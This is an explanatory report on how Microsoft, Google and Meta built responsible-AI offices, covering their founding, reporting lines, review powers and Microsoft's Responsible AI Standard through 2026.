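# Chief responsible AI officers and responsible-AI offices at Microsoft, Google and Meta

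## What responsible-AI offices are and how they began at Microsoft, Google and Meta

A responsible-AI office is a central team inside a company that writes rules for the company's AI systems, reviews products against those rules, or both. "Responsible AI" is the companies' name for work to keep AI systems fair, safe, private, transparent and accountable. Microsoft, Google and Facebook (which renamed itself Meta in 2021) set up such teams between 2017 and 2019. Microsoft's grew out of a research committee, Google's followed staff protests over a military contract, and Facebook's followed a privacy scandal.

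Of the three companies, only Microsoft used the title "chief responsible AI officer". The head of Google's team was a director of responsible innovation, and Facebook's was eventually a "distinguished technical lead".

### What the term covered around 2018

Most commercial AI in the late 2010s was machine learning built for narrow tasks. For example, engineers trained models on records of who had clicked which advertisements to predict future clicks. Such models learn whatever patterns are in their data, including unwelcome ones. Google Translate learned from hundreds of millions of translations on the web and gave one answer per query, so it tended to make "doctor" masculine and "nurse" feminine. Google's remedy, described in its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), was to show both the feminine and masculine forms for some words.

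The same mechanism did more damage when predictions affected people's liberty or housing. Hao (2021), in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, recalls a well-known study which found that an algorithm used on criminal defendants scored Black defendants as more likely to be rearrested than white defendants whose offences were equally or more serious. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development alleged that Facebook's algorithms inferred traits such as race from users' data and used them to target housing advertisements.

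Facial recognition was a separate concern because people objected partly to the use itself. Microsoft refused to supply it to a California police department that wanted to run it in real time on body-worn and dashboard cameras. Google held back a general-purpose facial recognition service that other firms could have built into their products until it had worked through the technical and policy questions.

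Facebook also used ranking systems, the models that choose what appears in a user's feed. Its engineers tested each new model on a small share of users and discarded it if likes, comments and shares fell too far. According to Hao, the models that did best on this test also favoured misinformation and extreme content. Facebook's own recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups, according to an internal company presentation from 2016.

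In most of these cases the software did what its makers had built it to do. The translation model reproduced its examples and the ranking models raised engagement, so a product team that tested only for performance had no reason to stop. In September 2018 Facebook was running thousands of models and had checked almost none of them for bias.

### Why the companies wanted a central team

In *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program*, Microsoft (2021) described overwhelming agreement across the field on principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency, but engineers had trouble applying them. When Microsoft tested the first version of its internal AI rulebook on ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams, some of them struggled with its open-ended questions and asked for concrete requirements. Google had deliberately kept its principles general so that they would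 still apply as technology changed. Someone therefore had to decide what the principles meant for a given product and what to do when two of them conflicted.

For responsible AI, Microsoft borrowed the "hub-and-spoke" arrangement it already used for privacy, security and accessibility. A central group sets the rules, and appointed staff in the engineering and sales teams help colleagues follow them. In *Facebook's five pillars of Responsible AI*, Facebook (2021) likewise compared its responsible-AI team to the dedicated group that ran its privacy work.

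Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, gave Hao a more general reason. When a problem is important, urgent and poorly defined, he said, the company creates a dedicated team, and product teams take on more of the work as the field matures. A Facebook spokesperson, however, said that work on how ranking spreads misinformation belonged to the various teams with the relevant expertise, because the company did not hand such problems to a single team. The two accounts are hard to reconcile and leave unclear which problems a central team was supposed to own.

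The companies were also thinking about regulation. Schroepfer expected Congress to legislate against algorithmic discrimination, and Hao argues that Facebook took an interest in bias in large part because it wanted to avoid rules that might slow its growth. Facebook disputes this and says it built the team because that was the right thing to do. Microsoft was more open about its interest in future law. Its 2020 fact sheet, *Our approach to responsible AI*, lists helping to shape new laws and standards among the office's functions.

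### Microsoft: from Aether to the Office of Responsible AI

Microsoft's programme began with Aether, an internal committee whose name stands for AI and ethics in engineering and research. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded it. At the time, Horvitz wrote in *Faculty Summit 2017 focuses on technical breakthroughs and societal influences* (2017) about growing debate over AI in high-stakes fields such as transportation and criminal justice.

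Sources disagree about whether the committee was created in 2016 or 2017. The 2020 fact sheet gives 2016, while MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?* gives 2017, as does Natasha Crampton, who now runs the Office of Responsible AI, in Microsoft's *Seven things to know about Responsible AI*. Most likely, Horvitz and Smith agreed on the committee in 2016 and it started work the next year. That fits the *Aether Committee* page on Eric Horvitz's website, which dates the founding to 2016 and treats 2017 as the committee's first year.

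Aether was an advisory body. Axios' *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics* (2019) reported that it included more than 100 employees and that Smith and Harry Shum, the head of AI and research, led it at executive level. Its working groups covered subjects such as bias, reliability and the explanation of AI decisions. In 2017 one of them proposed criteria for "sensitive uses", applications that needed a special review before deployment because they could seriously affect people's safety, life chances or rights. When a case raised a new question, the committee took it to Microsoft's senior leaders, often with several options and the trade-offs of each.

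In 2019 Aether helped to create the Office of Responsible AI, which took over those reviews and made them more formal. Crampton had been Aether's lead counsel, so she already knew the cases when she took charge of the new office. Asia Tech x Singapore's *Natasha Crampton*, a conference biography, calls her Microsoft's first chief responsible AI officer and dates the role to 2019. She still held the title in September 2026. In autumn 2019 Microsoft also issued the Responsible AI Standard, the rulebook that its pilot teams found too open-ended. Aether went back to advising on new and unsettled questions.

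The office sits below the Responsible AI Council, the executive body that oversees the programme. Smith leads the council with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer.

### Google: Project Maven and the AI Principles

The US Department of Defense hired Google to develop AI for analysing drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. *Google's new principles on AI need to be better* (Mcgregor and Ng, 2018) describes months of protest by Google's staff. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. Google did not renew the contract, and on 7 June 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI Principles.

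The document had two parts. Seven objectives said that AI should, among other things, benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be tested for safety and answer to people. A shorter list named four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- tools that collect or use information for surveillance in breach of international norms
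- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with generally recognised principles of human rights and international law

Under the first exclusion, Google could still go ahead with a risky technology where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the harm. The company also said it would keep working with armed forces on matters such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

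The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, attributes Google's AI principles to the 2018 protests over Project Maven in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). But according to Google's staff biography *Jen Gennai*, Gennai and a group of colleagues wrote the principles in 2017. If that date is right, the protests explain the timing of the announcement, and probably the prominence of the weapons clause, better than they explain why Google began drafting.

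Gennai founded Google's Responsible Innovation team, known internally as RESIN, in 2018 to apply the principles to projects. She had previously led user research in Google's trust and safety department and started a team that tested products for fairness. The new team included user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time. It made the first assessment of each project, and harder cases could go to a panel of senior experts or a council of executives. Six months after publishing the principles, Google reported more than 100 reviews.

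Kent Walker, then senior vice-president for global affairs, wrote that progress report, and his remit later included responsible innovation alongside law, public policy and compliance. Marian Croak, an engineering vice-president, took charge of a responsible-AI research group in 2021, and James Manyika joined the work in 2022, when he arrived as senior vice-president for technology and society.

### Facebook: the Society and AI Lab

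In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had taken personal data from the Facebook accounts of tens of millions of Americans. The scandal was about data more than AI, but it increased existing fears about how Facebook's algorithms used personal data. Schroepfer asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to start a team that would examine the algorithms' effect on society.

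Quiñonero Candela had built some of Facebook's first algorithms for targeting content at users, and then run the group that spread machine learning through its products. His new team, the Society and AI Lab, began in April 2018 with five people, one of whom brought an early tool for measuring bias in models. They planned to write guidelines for product teams first, and hoped the lab would later evaluate Facebook's AI projects and stop those that broke the guidelines.

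Published founding dates for Meta's Responsible AI team vary because the group changed its name. International Business Times UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* (2023) gives 2019. VentureBeat's *AI experts warn Facebook's anti-bias tool is completely insufficient* attributes a 2018 tool to the team. Hao, who interviewed Quiñonero Candela over many hours, gives the most detailed chronology: the group began as a lab in 2018 and took the name Responsible AI in 2020, when it merged with a team working on data privacy. On that evidence, 2018 is the better founding date.

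Facebook also had a Responsible Innovation team, unconnected with Google's. According to PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking 'are we the baddies?'*, it had a little over 20 members. It ran workshops and office hours to help product teams foresee harm.

### Four jobs under one name

The word "office" suggests a single function, but these teams did up to four different jobs, and each company divided them differently.

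One job of a responsible-AI office is to write rules that turn a principle such as fairness into something a product team can carry out. Microsoft gave this job to its Office of Responsible AI, which also handled training. More than 145,000 employees took its introductory course in 2020. Google's Responsible Innovation team developed standards and kept a record of precedents. Facebook's team was still building an AI impact assessment in 2021, three years after the team was founded.

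In a case review, a reviewer looks at one product, research paper or customer deal and recommends that it go ahead, change or stop. Microsoft handled just over 200 such cases between July 2019 and January 2021. Google counted hundreds of projects in the first year of its principles. The totals are not comparable because Microsoft counted only uses that met its "sensitive" criteria, while Google included everything from academic papers to commercial launches.

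**Research.** Researchers develop ways to measure and reduce harm. At Microsoft, Aether's working groups did most of this work and produced tools such as Fairlearn, which is used to detect and address bias. Google as a whole published 79 papers and 12 open-source tools in that first year. Facebook's team mainly did research and built tools. Its best-known product was Fairness Flow, which helps engineers see whether a model performs differently for different groups of people.

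**Advising on public policy.** A company needs someone to explain its views to lawmakers and report back on what they are planning. Crampton says her duties include tracking AI regulation and helping Microsoft form its positions. At Google, Walker's much larger department handled public policy. Facebook's team consulted regulators but shared that work with colleagues elsewhere in the company.

Of the four, only case review directly affects whether a particular product ships, and only if the reviewer's opinion is binding. A team can publish good research for years without having a say over a launch.

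### Timeline to December 2026

- 2016–2017: Horvitz and Smith found Aether at Microsoft, and it begins work.
- 2018: Microsoft adopts six AI principles.
- April 2018: Facebook starts the Society and AI Lab.
- June 2018: Google publishes its AI Principles.
- 2018: Gennai founds Google's Responsible Innovation team.
- 2019: Microsoft sets up the Office of Responsible AI and issues the first Responsible AI Standard.
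- 2020: Facebook merges the Society and AI Lab into a new Responsible AI team.
- September 2021: Quiñonero Candela's time as technical lead for Responsible AI ends, according to MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Perspectives*.
- June 2022: Microsoft publishes the second version of its Standard.
- June 2022: Meta (2022) announces the move of its Responsible AI organisation into its Social Impact team.
- 2022: Meta closes its separate Responsible Innovation team.
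- 2022: Google's Responsible Innovation team joins the Office of Compliance and Integrity, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022).
- March 2023: Microsoft lays off its Ethics and Society team, a group separate from the Office of Responsible AI.
- November 2023: Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team and moves most of the staff to generative AI, Reuters reports.
- January 2024: Google splits up its Responsible Innovation team.
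- May 2024: Microsoft releases its first Responsible AI Transparency Report.
- February 2025: Google rewrites its AI Principles and drops the list of applications it would not pursue.
- February 2025: Microsoft publishes its Frontier Governance Framework, on large-scale risks from the most capable models.
- 2026: Microsoft extends its Standard to AI systems that it deploys as well as those it builds, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

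## Who the responsible-AI leaders reported to and what they could decide

Responsible-AI leaders can hold up a launch only if they have decision rights, meaning the formal power to approve, delay, change or stop a product or deal. Reporting lines matter too, because a reviewer who depends on a product manager for promotion has a reason to agree with that manager. Microsoft put its chief responsible AI officer under the company's president and appointed people inside each business group to apply her office's rules. Google divided the work among a director in compliance, a vice-president in research and several committees of executives, which had the clearest power to refuse.

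### Microsoft's chain of command

Natasha Crampton reported to Brad Smith in May 2023, as she explained in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*. It is less certain whether she still reports directly to him. She signed the foreword to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) with Teresa Hutson, a corporate vice-president, but the shared signature does not establish whether one manages the other. Crampton signed the 2026 foreword alone.

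Smith also leads the Responsible AI Council with Kevin Scott. If a business group disputed advice from Crampton's office and the dispute reached the council, Smith, her superior, would be one of the council's two leaders. Scott, who set the company's technology vision and oversaw Microsoft Research, represented the technical side. Crampton called the meetings challenging because members had to confront difficult questions, but she gave no example of a product the council had stopped.

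Below the council there is a chain of roles, which Microsoft has extended since it started its "champions" programme in 2020:

- Corporate vice-presidents sit on the council and answer for how their own groups follow the rules. They come from engineering, sales and other business functions.
- Division leads run the processes from day to day and keep the vice-presidents informed.
- Lead champions tell their teams about changes in policy and help to carry them out.
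- Champions advise colleagues and review their projects.

This arrangement prevents executives who run product groups from treating responsible AI as somebody else's job, but it also gives them seats on the body that oversees their work. A vice-president who wants to ship a product therefore helps judge whether its controls are adequate.

The council meets quarterly, and Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features from July 2025 to June 2026, or more than 600 for each council meeting. Staff below the council must therefore settle nearly all of them.

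### The board's role at Microsoft

Microsoft has described the office's link to its board of directors in conflicting terms. *Responsible AI*, a Microsoft article about AI projects in the company's own IT department, says the office "reports into the Microsoft Board of Directors". In its 2025 transparency report, Microsoft wrote that it regularly reports progress to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee and asks it for guidance. A year later, Microsoft wrote that its responsible-AI leaders "regularly engage" with the committee.

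These statements are compatible if "reports into" means supplying information. A diagram in the 2025 report shows executive leadership between the board and the office, which matches Crampton's account of reporting to Smith. Most likely, Smith managed Crampton, while the committee received progress updates and gave advice.

Contact with a board committee can still help a responsible-AI officer. Directors oversee the chief executive, so Crampton could in principle warn them of a risk that other managers preferred to ignore. How much this helps depends on whether she can ask for a meeting herself and speak without her superiors in the room, and Microsoft's descriptions cover neither point.

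### Staffing and the champions' independence

In May 2023 Crampton counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI across Microsoft, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of a wider job. Microsoft's next published figure was 400, more than half of them full time, according to The Star's *Microsoft boosts responsible AI team from 350 to 400 personnel* (2024). The additions included new hires and existing employees.

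The full-time group therefore grew from 129 to more than 200 while the total grew by about 50, so the number of part-timers must have fallen from roughly 220 to fewer than 200. Some of them probably moved to full-time work, which would fit Crampton's 2023 promise to assign more people to the subject full time.

Both totals include people in policy, engineering, research and sales, many of whom work for a business group, so neither gives the size of the Office of Responsible AI itself. The office has far fewer than 400 independent reviewers.

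Engineers in Microsoft's IT department register each new AI system in an internal tool and name the responsible-AI champion who should review it. The champion works in the same division and reviews the team's impact assessment, which describes the system's purpose and possible harms. A champion may therefore have to question a project that the division's own leaders want to release.

Champions also have advantages over outside reviewers because they know the product and can raise a problem during design, when changes are easier to make than just before launch. Padmanabha Reddy Madhu, one of the department's champions, praised the tool for bringing champions in at that stage.

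Microsoft limits the conflict of interest by adding experts from the Office of Responsible AI, security, privacy and other teams to the review when a project includes generative AI or a sensitive use. Employees can also report concerns anonymously, according to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), and the company has since updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI.

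The central experts, however, depend on staff in the divisions to tell them about sensitive cases. There is some evidence that they do. Staff who build custom systems for customers submitted about 30% of the sensitive-use cases that Microsoft reviewed in the year to June 2026, although each submission could delay or complicate a sale. This figure does not show how many cases went unreported.

### What Microsoft's office could decide

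Microsoft's responsible-AI office has its firmest authority over rules. It decides which new policies the company needs and leads the drafting, consulting researchers, engineers and lawyers. It also defines "restricted uses", the applications of AI that Microsoft limits or forbids. When the European Union banned practices such as social scoring, Microsoft created new restricted uses to match, changed its customer contracts and issued guidance to its sales staff.

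The office's power over a particular launch is harder to establish. Microsoft tells project teams that a system is ready to go live if it clears all the requirements and reviews. This implies that a reviewer who withholds clearance at least delays the release. But Microsoft does not explain there who decides when a senior product executive rejects the reviewer's finding. The article calls the office the company's "compass" and gives the council the "steering wheel", which suggests that the office advises and executives make the final decision.

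Microsoft used similar language in 2026, when it wrote that the sensitive-uses programme provides "oversight" and that the office gives teams "guidance". A team might follow such guidance every time, particularly if ignoring it meant an argument with Smith, the company's president. But that influence would depend on how much Smith supported the office, so it would be weaker than a written right to stop a product.

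### Google's director and the move into compliance

Jen Gennai led Google's Responsible Innovation team as a director, a rank below vice-president. The team began with half a dozen full-time employees, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). By 2021, hundreds of people across dozens of teams helped apply the AI Principles, but most did not work for Gennai.

In 2022 Google moved the review team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity, which checks whether others follow laws and company policies. The office was part of the global affairs organisation under Kent Walker. Google presented the move as a sign of maturity that would bring more centralised governance across its products.

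Google relied heavily on volunteers as well. Its "Principles Pioneers", who tested products for unfairness and other harms, grew from 75 people in late 2021 to 423 in 98 offices a year later. They did this work in the fifth of their working week that Google lets employees spend on their own projects, and they needed a manager's permission. This put them in a weaker position than Microsoft's part-timers, whose job descriptions include such work.

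Google has described its reviewers' powers in different ways. In 2019 it wrote that the senior experts who took harder cases from Gennai's team had the authority to make launch decisions. *The AI Principles Review Process*, its undated one-page summary, says that "reviewers" decide whether to pursue an application. By 2022 Google wrote that reviewers gave "launch guidance", which could mean approval, approval with recommendations or a thorough rework.

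The accounts are consistent if "reviewers" included the senior experts. In that case, Gennai's staff examined the project and proposed changes, and if the product team objected, more senior people made the decision. Most product-fairness reviews in 2022 ended in approval to launch on the condition that the team apply the reviewers' suggestions.

### The Advanced Technology Review Council

Google sent its most difficult cases to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating committee of senior executives from product, research and business teams. The council heard disputes that lower reviewers could not settle, and cases likely to set a precedent. It could also make policy for several product areas at once, which Gennai's team could not do alone. 9to5Google noted that when Google first described its review structure, it did not publicly name the leaders or members of any of the groups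 involved.

Google has published three of the council's decisions:

- In 2018 it backed a proposal from Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to other organisations, to hold back general-purpose facial recognition.
- Some years later it approved a much narrower Cloud product that recognises celebrities, after consultation inside and outside the company.
- In 2021 it ruled that research on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could continue cautiously. It forbade the launch of any such model without a full AI Principles review.

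The facial recognition decision is the best evidence that Google's process could block something with commercial value, although Cloud's own reviewers refused first and the council then confirmed their refusal. The language-model decision was more limited, because it required a review but left the outcome open.

The council's members were among the executives who stood to gain from new products, so they had a conflict of interest. But as executives, they also had the authority to enforce a refusal. A committee of ethicists could have been more impartial but still failed to persuade a business unit.

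### Committees inside Google Cloud

Google Cloud had two review committees of its own, one for products and one for early customer deals that needed custom AI. Four senior executives from different functions sat on the deal committee. All four had to agree before it reached a decision, but the committee could refer a case to a higher level.

These committees turned down business. In 2019 the product committee considered tools for judging people's creditworthiness. It concluded that the data and technology of the time could produce unequal results by race, gender and other characteristics, and it confirmed that view in mid-2020. The deal committee then declined many custom creditworthiness projects. Cloud eventually paused all custom AI work in this area, and Google reported that the pause was still in force in late 2021.

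Microsoft's public descriptions of its office don't include a rule as specific as the four-person unanimity rule. At least on paper, some reviewers inside a Google product division had more authority to make decisions than Crampton's central office.

### The external council of 2019

Google also tried to add outside advice. In a launch document dated 26 March, Google (2019) introduced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which would consider complex challenges under the company's AI Principles. The eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Another member, Dyan Gibbens, ran a company that worked on automation in energy and defence.

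Google's external advisory council was to meet four times in 2019 to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions but gave the members no power over products. It ended the council on 4 April, nine days after the date on the launch document (ten days according to TechRadar's *Google dissolves AI ethics council*). In an update to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), Google said only that the group could not work as intended "in the current environment".

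The council could only advise, so its closure took no decision rights away from anyone. But Google lost a standing group of outsiders who could have compared one case with the next. In the review process that Google summarised, reviewers consulted trusted external advisers, such as human rights experts, when they considered it necessary. Google's own staff therefore chose what to ask and whom to ask.

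### Croak, Manyika and the research side

In February 2021 Google put its responsible-AI research under a single vice-president, Marian Croak, who had managed the reliability of Google's services. She reported to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, described the change as an attempt to stabilise the groups after a dispute over ethics research. According to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, Croak's new centre included most of the teams and individuals working on the responsible use of AI.

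By the end of that year the centre combined dozens of research and technical teams and was growing to 200 experts. It gave product teams research, tools and technical advice. Gennai, a director with a smaller staff, ran the separate team that handled the AI Principles reviews, and so was more directly involved in launch decisions than the centre's vice-president.

James Manyika, the senior vice-president for technology and society, outranked both of them. His title suggests a broad interest in how technology affects people, but it does not show that he could approve or stop a product.

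Google still had no single counterpart to Crampton in February 2026. Two vice-presidents, Laurie Richardson and Helen King, presented its annual responsible-AI report in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (2026). Richardson ran trust and safety at Google, and King was responsible for similar questions at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. Google now puts application launches through expert risk reviews and several review forums, according to its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2026), while a forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases.

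Board oversight at Google developed later and around a different subject. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024) published a shareholder proposal to make the audit and compliance committee of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, expressly responsible for AI. The committee's charter already covered privacy, security and human rights. By 2026 Google had a council on artificial general intelligence, a possible future AI with broadly human-level abilities. The council includes senior managers and Alphabet directors and makes recommendations about long-term risks and benefits, which is different from a reviewer telling directors about a faulty product.

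### The two offices compared

The table compares Crampton's office with Gennai's team up to January 2024, when Google split that team up.

| | Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI | Google's Responsible Innovation team |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's rank | Chief responsible AI officer | Director |
| Leader's superior | Brad Smith, president (2023) | Not published; the team sat in the Office of Compliance and Integrity from 2022 |
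| Power to write rules | Led policy for the whole company and defined restricted uses | Developed standards and precedents; senior executives set policy across products |
| Power to stop a launch | Projects had to clear review; final authority in a dispute not published | Could recommend changes; senior experts and executives decided hard cases |
| Access to the board | Regular contact with a board committee | Not published |
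| Staffing | Office: not published. Whole company: nearly 350, of whom 129 full time (May 2023); 400, more than half full time (published May 2024) | About six full-time staff in 2018; later headcount not published |

Microsoft's leader held a higher position than Google's and had better documented access to directors. Google published more about who made the final decision and gave examples of products its committees refused. Outsiders can therefore check Microsoft's structure more easily than its results, while the reverse is true for Google.

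### Does a legal or policy reporting line make reviewers independent?

Both companies eventually placed their central reviewers outside the product groups. The argument for this is that the manager of a delayed product then cannot cut the reviewer's pay or fire the reviewer. A compliance department also has established ways to track problems and reach every part of the company. According to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), Google further integrated its AI reviews into its company-wide risk management system in 2023 and more than doubled the number of reviews to over 500. Some of that increase, and perhaps most of it, came from the number of generative AI products Google was preparing.

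A responsible-AI office outside the product groups is still part of the company. Its lawyers and policy staff have a duty to protect their employer, and a finding that helps the public may expose the employer to criticism or lawsuits. Researchers in Google's Ethical AI group told Bloomberg that the legal department had come to play an unhealthy role in their work. In February 2021 Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, gave lawyers a permanent role advising research leaders about sensitive papers.

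Researchers from the same group had already run into this problem in an earlier study. In 2020 they wanted to test whether data from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, showed differences in how well its system detected pedestrians with different skin tones. Google's lawyers asked them to speak to Waymo first, which led to months of meetings. Waymo reasonably wanted any conclusions to be reliable and accurate, but it also kept the right to decide whether the researchers could publish. The case involved research rather than a product launch, so it is only indirect evidence about reviewers like Gennai's.

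The argument against having reviewers report through the legal department is that it leaves them too far from the engineers. Crampton accepted part of this argument, writing that a single team or discipline could not have met Microsoft's objectives, which is why the company put champions in the business groups. Placing them there brings back some of the dependence on product managers that a separate reporting line removes.

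Working close to engineers did not guarantee influence either. Google's Ethical AI group was in the research division, among people who built the technology, but it could not require anyone to act on its advice. Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led the group, told Bloomberg that colleagues took its advice on facial-analysis software seriously only after people two levels above her repeated it.

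Google Cloud's committees were close to the business but could still say no, because their members were senior and decisions required their agreement. This suggests that the department reviewers report to matters less than whether a launch requires their consent. Reporting to legal or policy makes it safer for reviewers to refuse, but their refusal is only advisory if the product can ship anyway.

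Microsoft's AI Red Team, a central group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, tests the models and products that the company rates as high risk. It operates independently of the teams that build them. For lower-risk products, developers generally do the manual testing themselves, and other staff check the results before launch. How much independent scrutiny a product receives therefore depends on its initial risk rating.

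## How written principles became requirements for product teams

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard breaks the company's six AI principles down into goals, and most of the goals into steps that a product team must carry out and document. Google's AI Principles gave teams less detail, but from 2018 they included a list of applications that Google would not build. Google dropped the list in February 2025, and Microsoft has changed its Standard several times since 2019, both without needing outside permission.

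### Fairness, from principle to evidence

The second version of the Standard, released in June 2022, has 17 goals grouped under the six principles (Microsoft, 2022). Three of them, on privacy, security and accessibility, refer teams to existing company policies. The other 14 have their own numbered requirements. When it announced the release, Microsoft (2022) explained that goals are outcomes teams must strive for, while requirements are steps they must take. The Standard also recommends optional tools for many of the steps.

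The fairness goals grew partly out of a March 2020 academic study, which found that speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft concluded that its own testing had not covered enough of the variety in how people speak. It brought in a sociolinguist, an expert on how speech differs between communities, and set out to collect more data. It then wrote the approach into the Standard.

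| Level | Text or record in the fairness example |
|---|---|
| Principle | Fairness |
| Goal F1 | AI systems provide "a similar quality of service for identified demographic groups, including marginalized groups" |
| Requirement F1.4 | For each measure, the team documents "the target maximum (absolute or relative) performance difference between groups" |
| Evidence to file | The targets, the test results and the reasons for any remaining gaps |

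F1.4 is one of nine requirements under this goal. A team building a speech-to-text product would work through them roughly as follows:

1. Name the groups that may get worse service, including groups that combine several factors, such as age and region.
2. Check whether the data covers those groups, and collect more where it does not.
3. Choose the measures of performance and the test data.
4. Set the targets, which can include a minimum standard for every group as well as a maximum gap between groups.
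5. Test the system against the targets.
6. Rethink the design where the results fall short, with a lawyer's advice on trade-offs.
7. Record any justifiable reasons for the remaining gaps, such as background noise.
8. File the results and decide how often to repeat the tests.
9. Tell customers which groups the system may serve less well.

A reviewer can check whether the team took each step, but it is harder to check whether the team was strict enough, because teams set their own numerical targets under the Standard. Suppose a system gets 10% of words wrong for white speakers and 19% for Black speakers. It would fail if the team allowed a gap of 5 percentage points but pass if the team allowed 10, even though it makes nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers, about the same disparity that the 2020 study reported.

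Leaving the numbers open makes sense, because a gap that is tolerable in automatic captions for a cooking video could be dangerous in a system that records a patient's symptoms. But someone other than the product team then has to judge the target, and the fairness goal does not specify who.

### What happens when a product misses its target

Goal F1 does not forbid releasing a product that misses its fairness targets, but the team must try to improve the system, explain any remaining shortfall and inform customers. Under some other goals, such as the one on human oversight, the team must also consult its named reviewers and write a plan for managing the shortfall until it can be fixed.

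Some sensitive uses require higher quality than a product's ordinary uses. If a system cannot meet the criteria for such a use, the Office of Responsible AI reviews the results and decides how to proceed. This written authority is firmer than its usual powers, and clearer than Microsoft's descriptions of the office as a "compass" suggest. It covers only a small part of what Microsoft releases.

The rules for the other two fairness goals become looser as the harms become harder to measure. Goal F2 applies to systems that help distribute opportunities or resources in seven fields, including finance, employment and housing. The team compares rates, such as the share of applicants from each group who get a loan, and again sets its own maximum difference. Goal F3, which aims to minimise stereotyping and demeaning output from systems that describe or depict people, has no numerical target. Microsoft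 acknowledged that methods for reducing these harms were less advanced than methods for the first two goals.

Generative AI made that weakness more important. Chatbots and image generators often describe or depict people, so the fairness goal with the least exact test applies to many of Microsoft's most prominent new products.

The Standard affected at least one product that Microsoft was already selling. Its "fit for purpose" goal requires teams to show that a system solves the problem it is meant to solve. While bringing its Azure Face service into line with the Standard, Microsoft decided to retire features that claimed to infer emotions from faces, along with features that guessed attributes such as gender and age. Experts inside and outside the company had pointed out that scientists do not agree on what an emotion is, and that inferences about emotion do not carry over well between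 regions and groups. Privacy was also a concern. Microsoft says that cases like this shaped the Standard, so the rule and the decision probably developed together.

### The impact assessment

Teams start with an impact assessment, a form on which they describe what they want to build and whom it could harm. They must complete it early, typically while defining the product, and get the required approvals before development starts.

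In Microsoft's (2022) published template, the team first lists each intended use, stating who will use the system, for what task and where. For each use, the team then names the people affected and the potential benefits and harms to each. It also rates how new the technology is, how complex the task and surroundings are, and how much control people keep. The scale for human control has five levels, ranging from people only dealing with technical alerts to the system needing a person's approval before it can proceed.

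Later pages deal with failure, deliberate misuse and uses the company restricts. Three yes-or-no questions cover sensitive uses, and a "yes" sends the case to the Office of Responsible AI for individual review.

The form also determines which other rules apply. Some goals cover all AI systems, while others depend on what the system does. The team marks each conditional goal "yes" or "no". A "yes" commits the team to all the requirements under that goal, and the team must explain any "no" on transparency or fairness.

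This gives the team a good deal of influence over its own obligations. The people who want to build the product fill in the form, so it omits any harm they fail to imagine. In the speech-to-text example, a team that never lists speakers of a particular dialect has no reason to test the product on them. The Standard recommends working with members of the affected groups, which would help, but does not require it.

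At a minimum, the project's own PM (product or program manager) should verify that the assessment is complete, and each division decides what further approvals to require. The assessment can therefore be a serious check in some divisions and a formality in others.

Timing is another difficulty because a team knows least about its product at the beginning. Microsoft requires an update at least once a year, whenever the team adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

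### Versions of the Standard since 2019

After pilot teams found the 2019 version too open-ended, a group of researchers, engineers and policy experts spent a year writing the second. Generative AI products began to spread soon afterward, and in 2023 Microsoft added requirements for them. In 2024 and 2025 it issued further guidance, including on persistent memory and agents that operate a computer for a user.

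By then teams had to follow the 2022 text, the 2023 additions and several pieces of guidance. Most of the 2022 text's goals also apply to an "AI system", which was becoming an awkward unit because a current product may combine several models, some from other companies, with a platform and outside tools. A team that bought its model from another company, for example, can do little with a rule about training data.

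The 2026 version, which more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped develop, deals with this by dividing the rules in three ways, first by Microsoft's role. A Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for customers. A new Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft deploys for its own staff or for the public through its websites and products.

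A team working under the Deployer Chapter starts with the original developer's documentation and checks whether its planned use is sensitive or restricted. Restricted uses cannot go ahead. For other uses, the team assesses what could go wrong in its setting, reduces the risks where appropriate, and writes down the remaining risk and its reasons for proceeding. It must also have a plan for incidents and tell users about the application's limits.

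Within the Developer Chapter, the rules differ by layer of technology:

- Models are the trained systems at the base, such as Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1.
- Platform services, such as Foundry Agent Service, let customers build and run their own AI products.
- Applications, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, are what users see.

Agents have no layer of their own, because a model, a platform or an application can each have agentic features.

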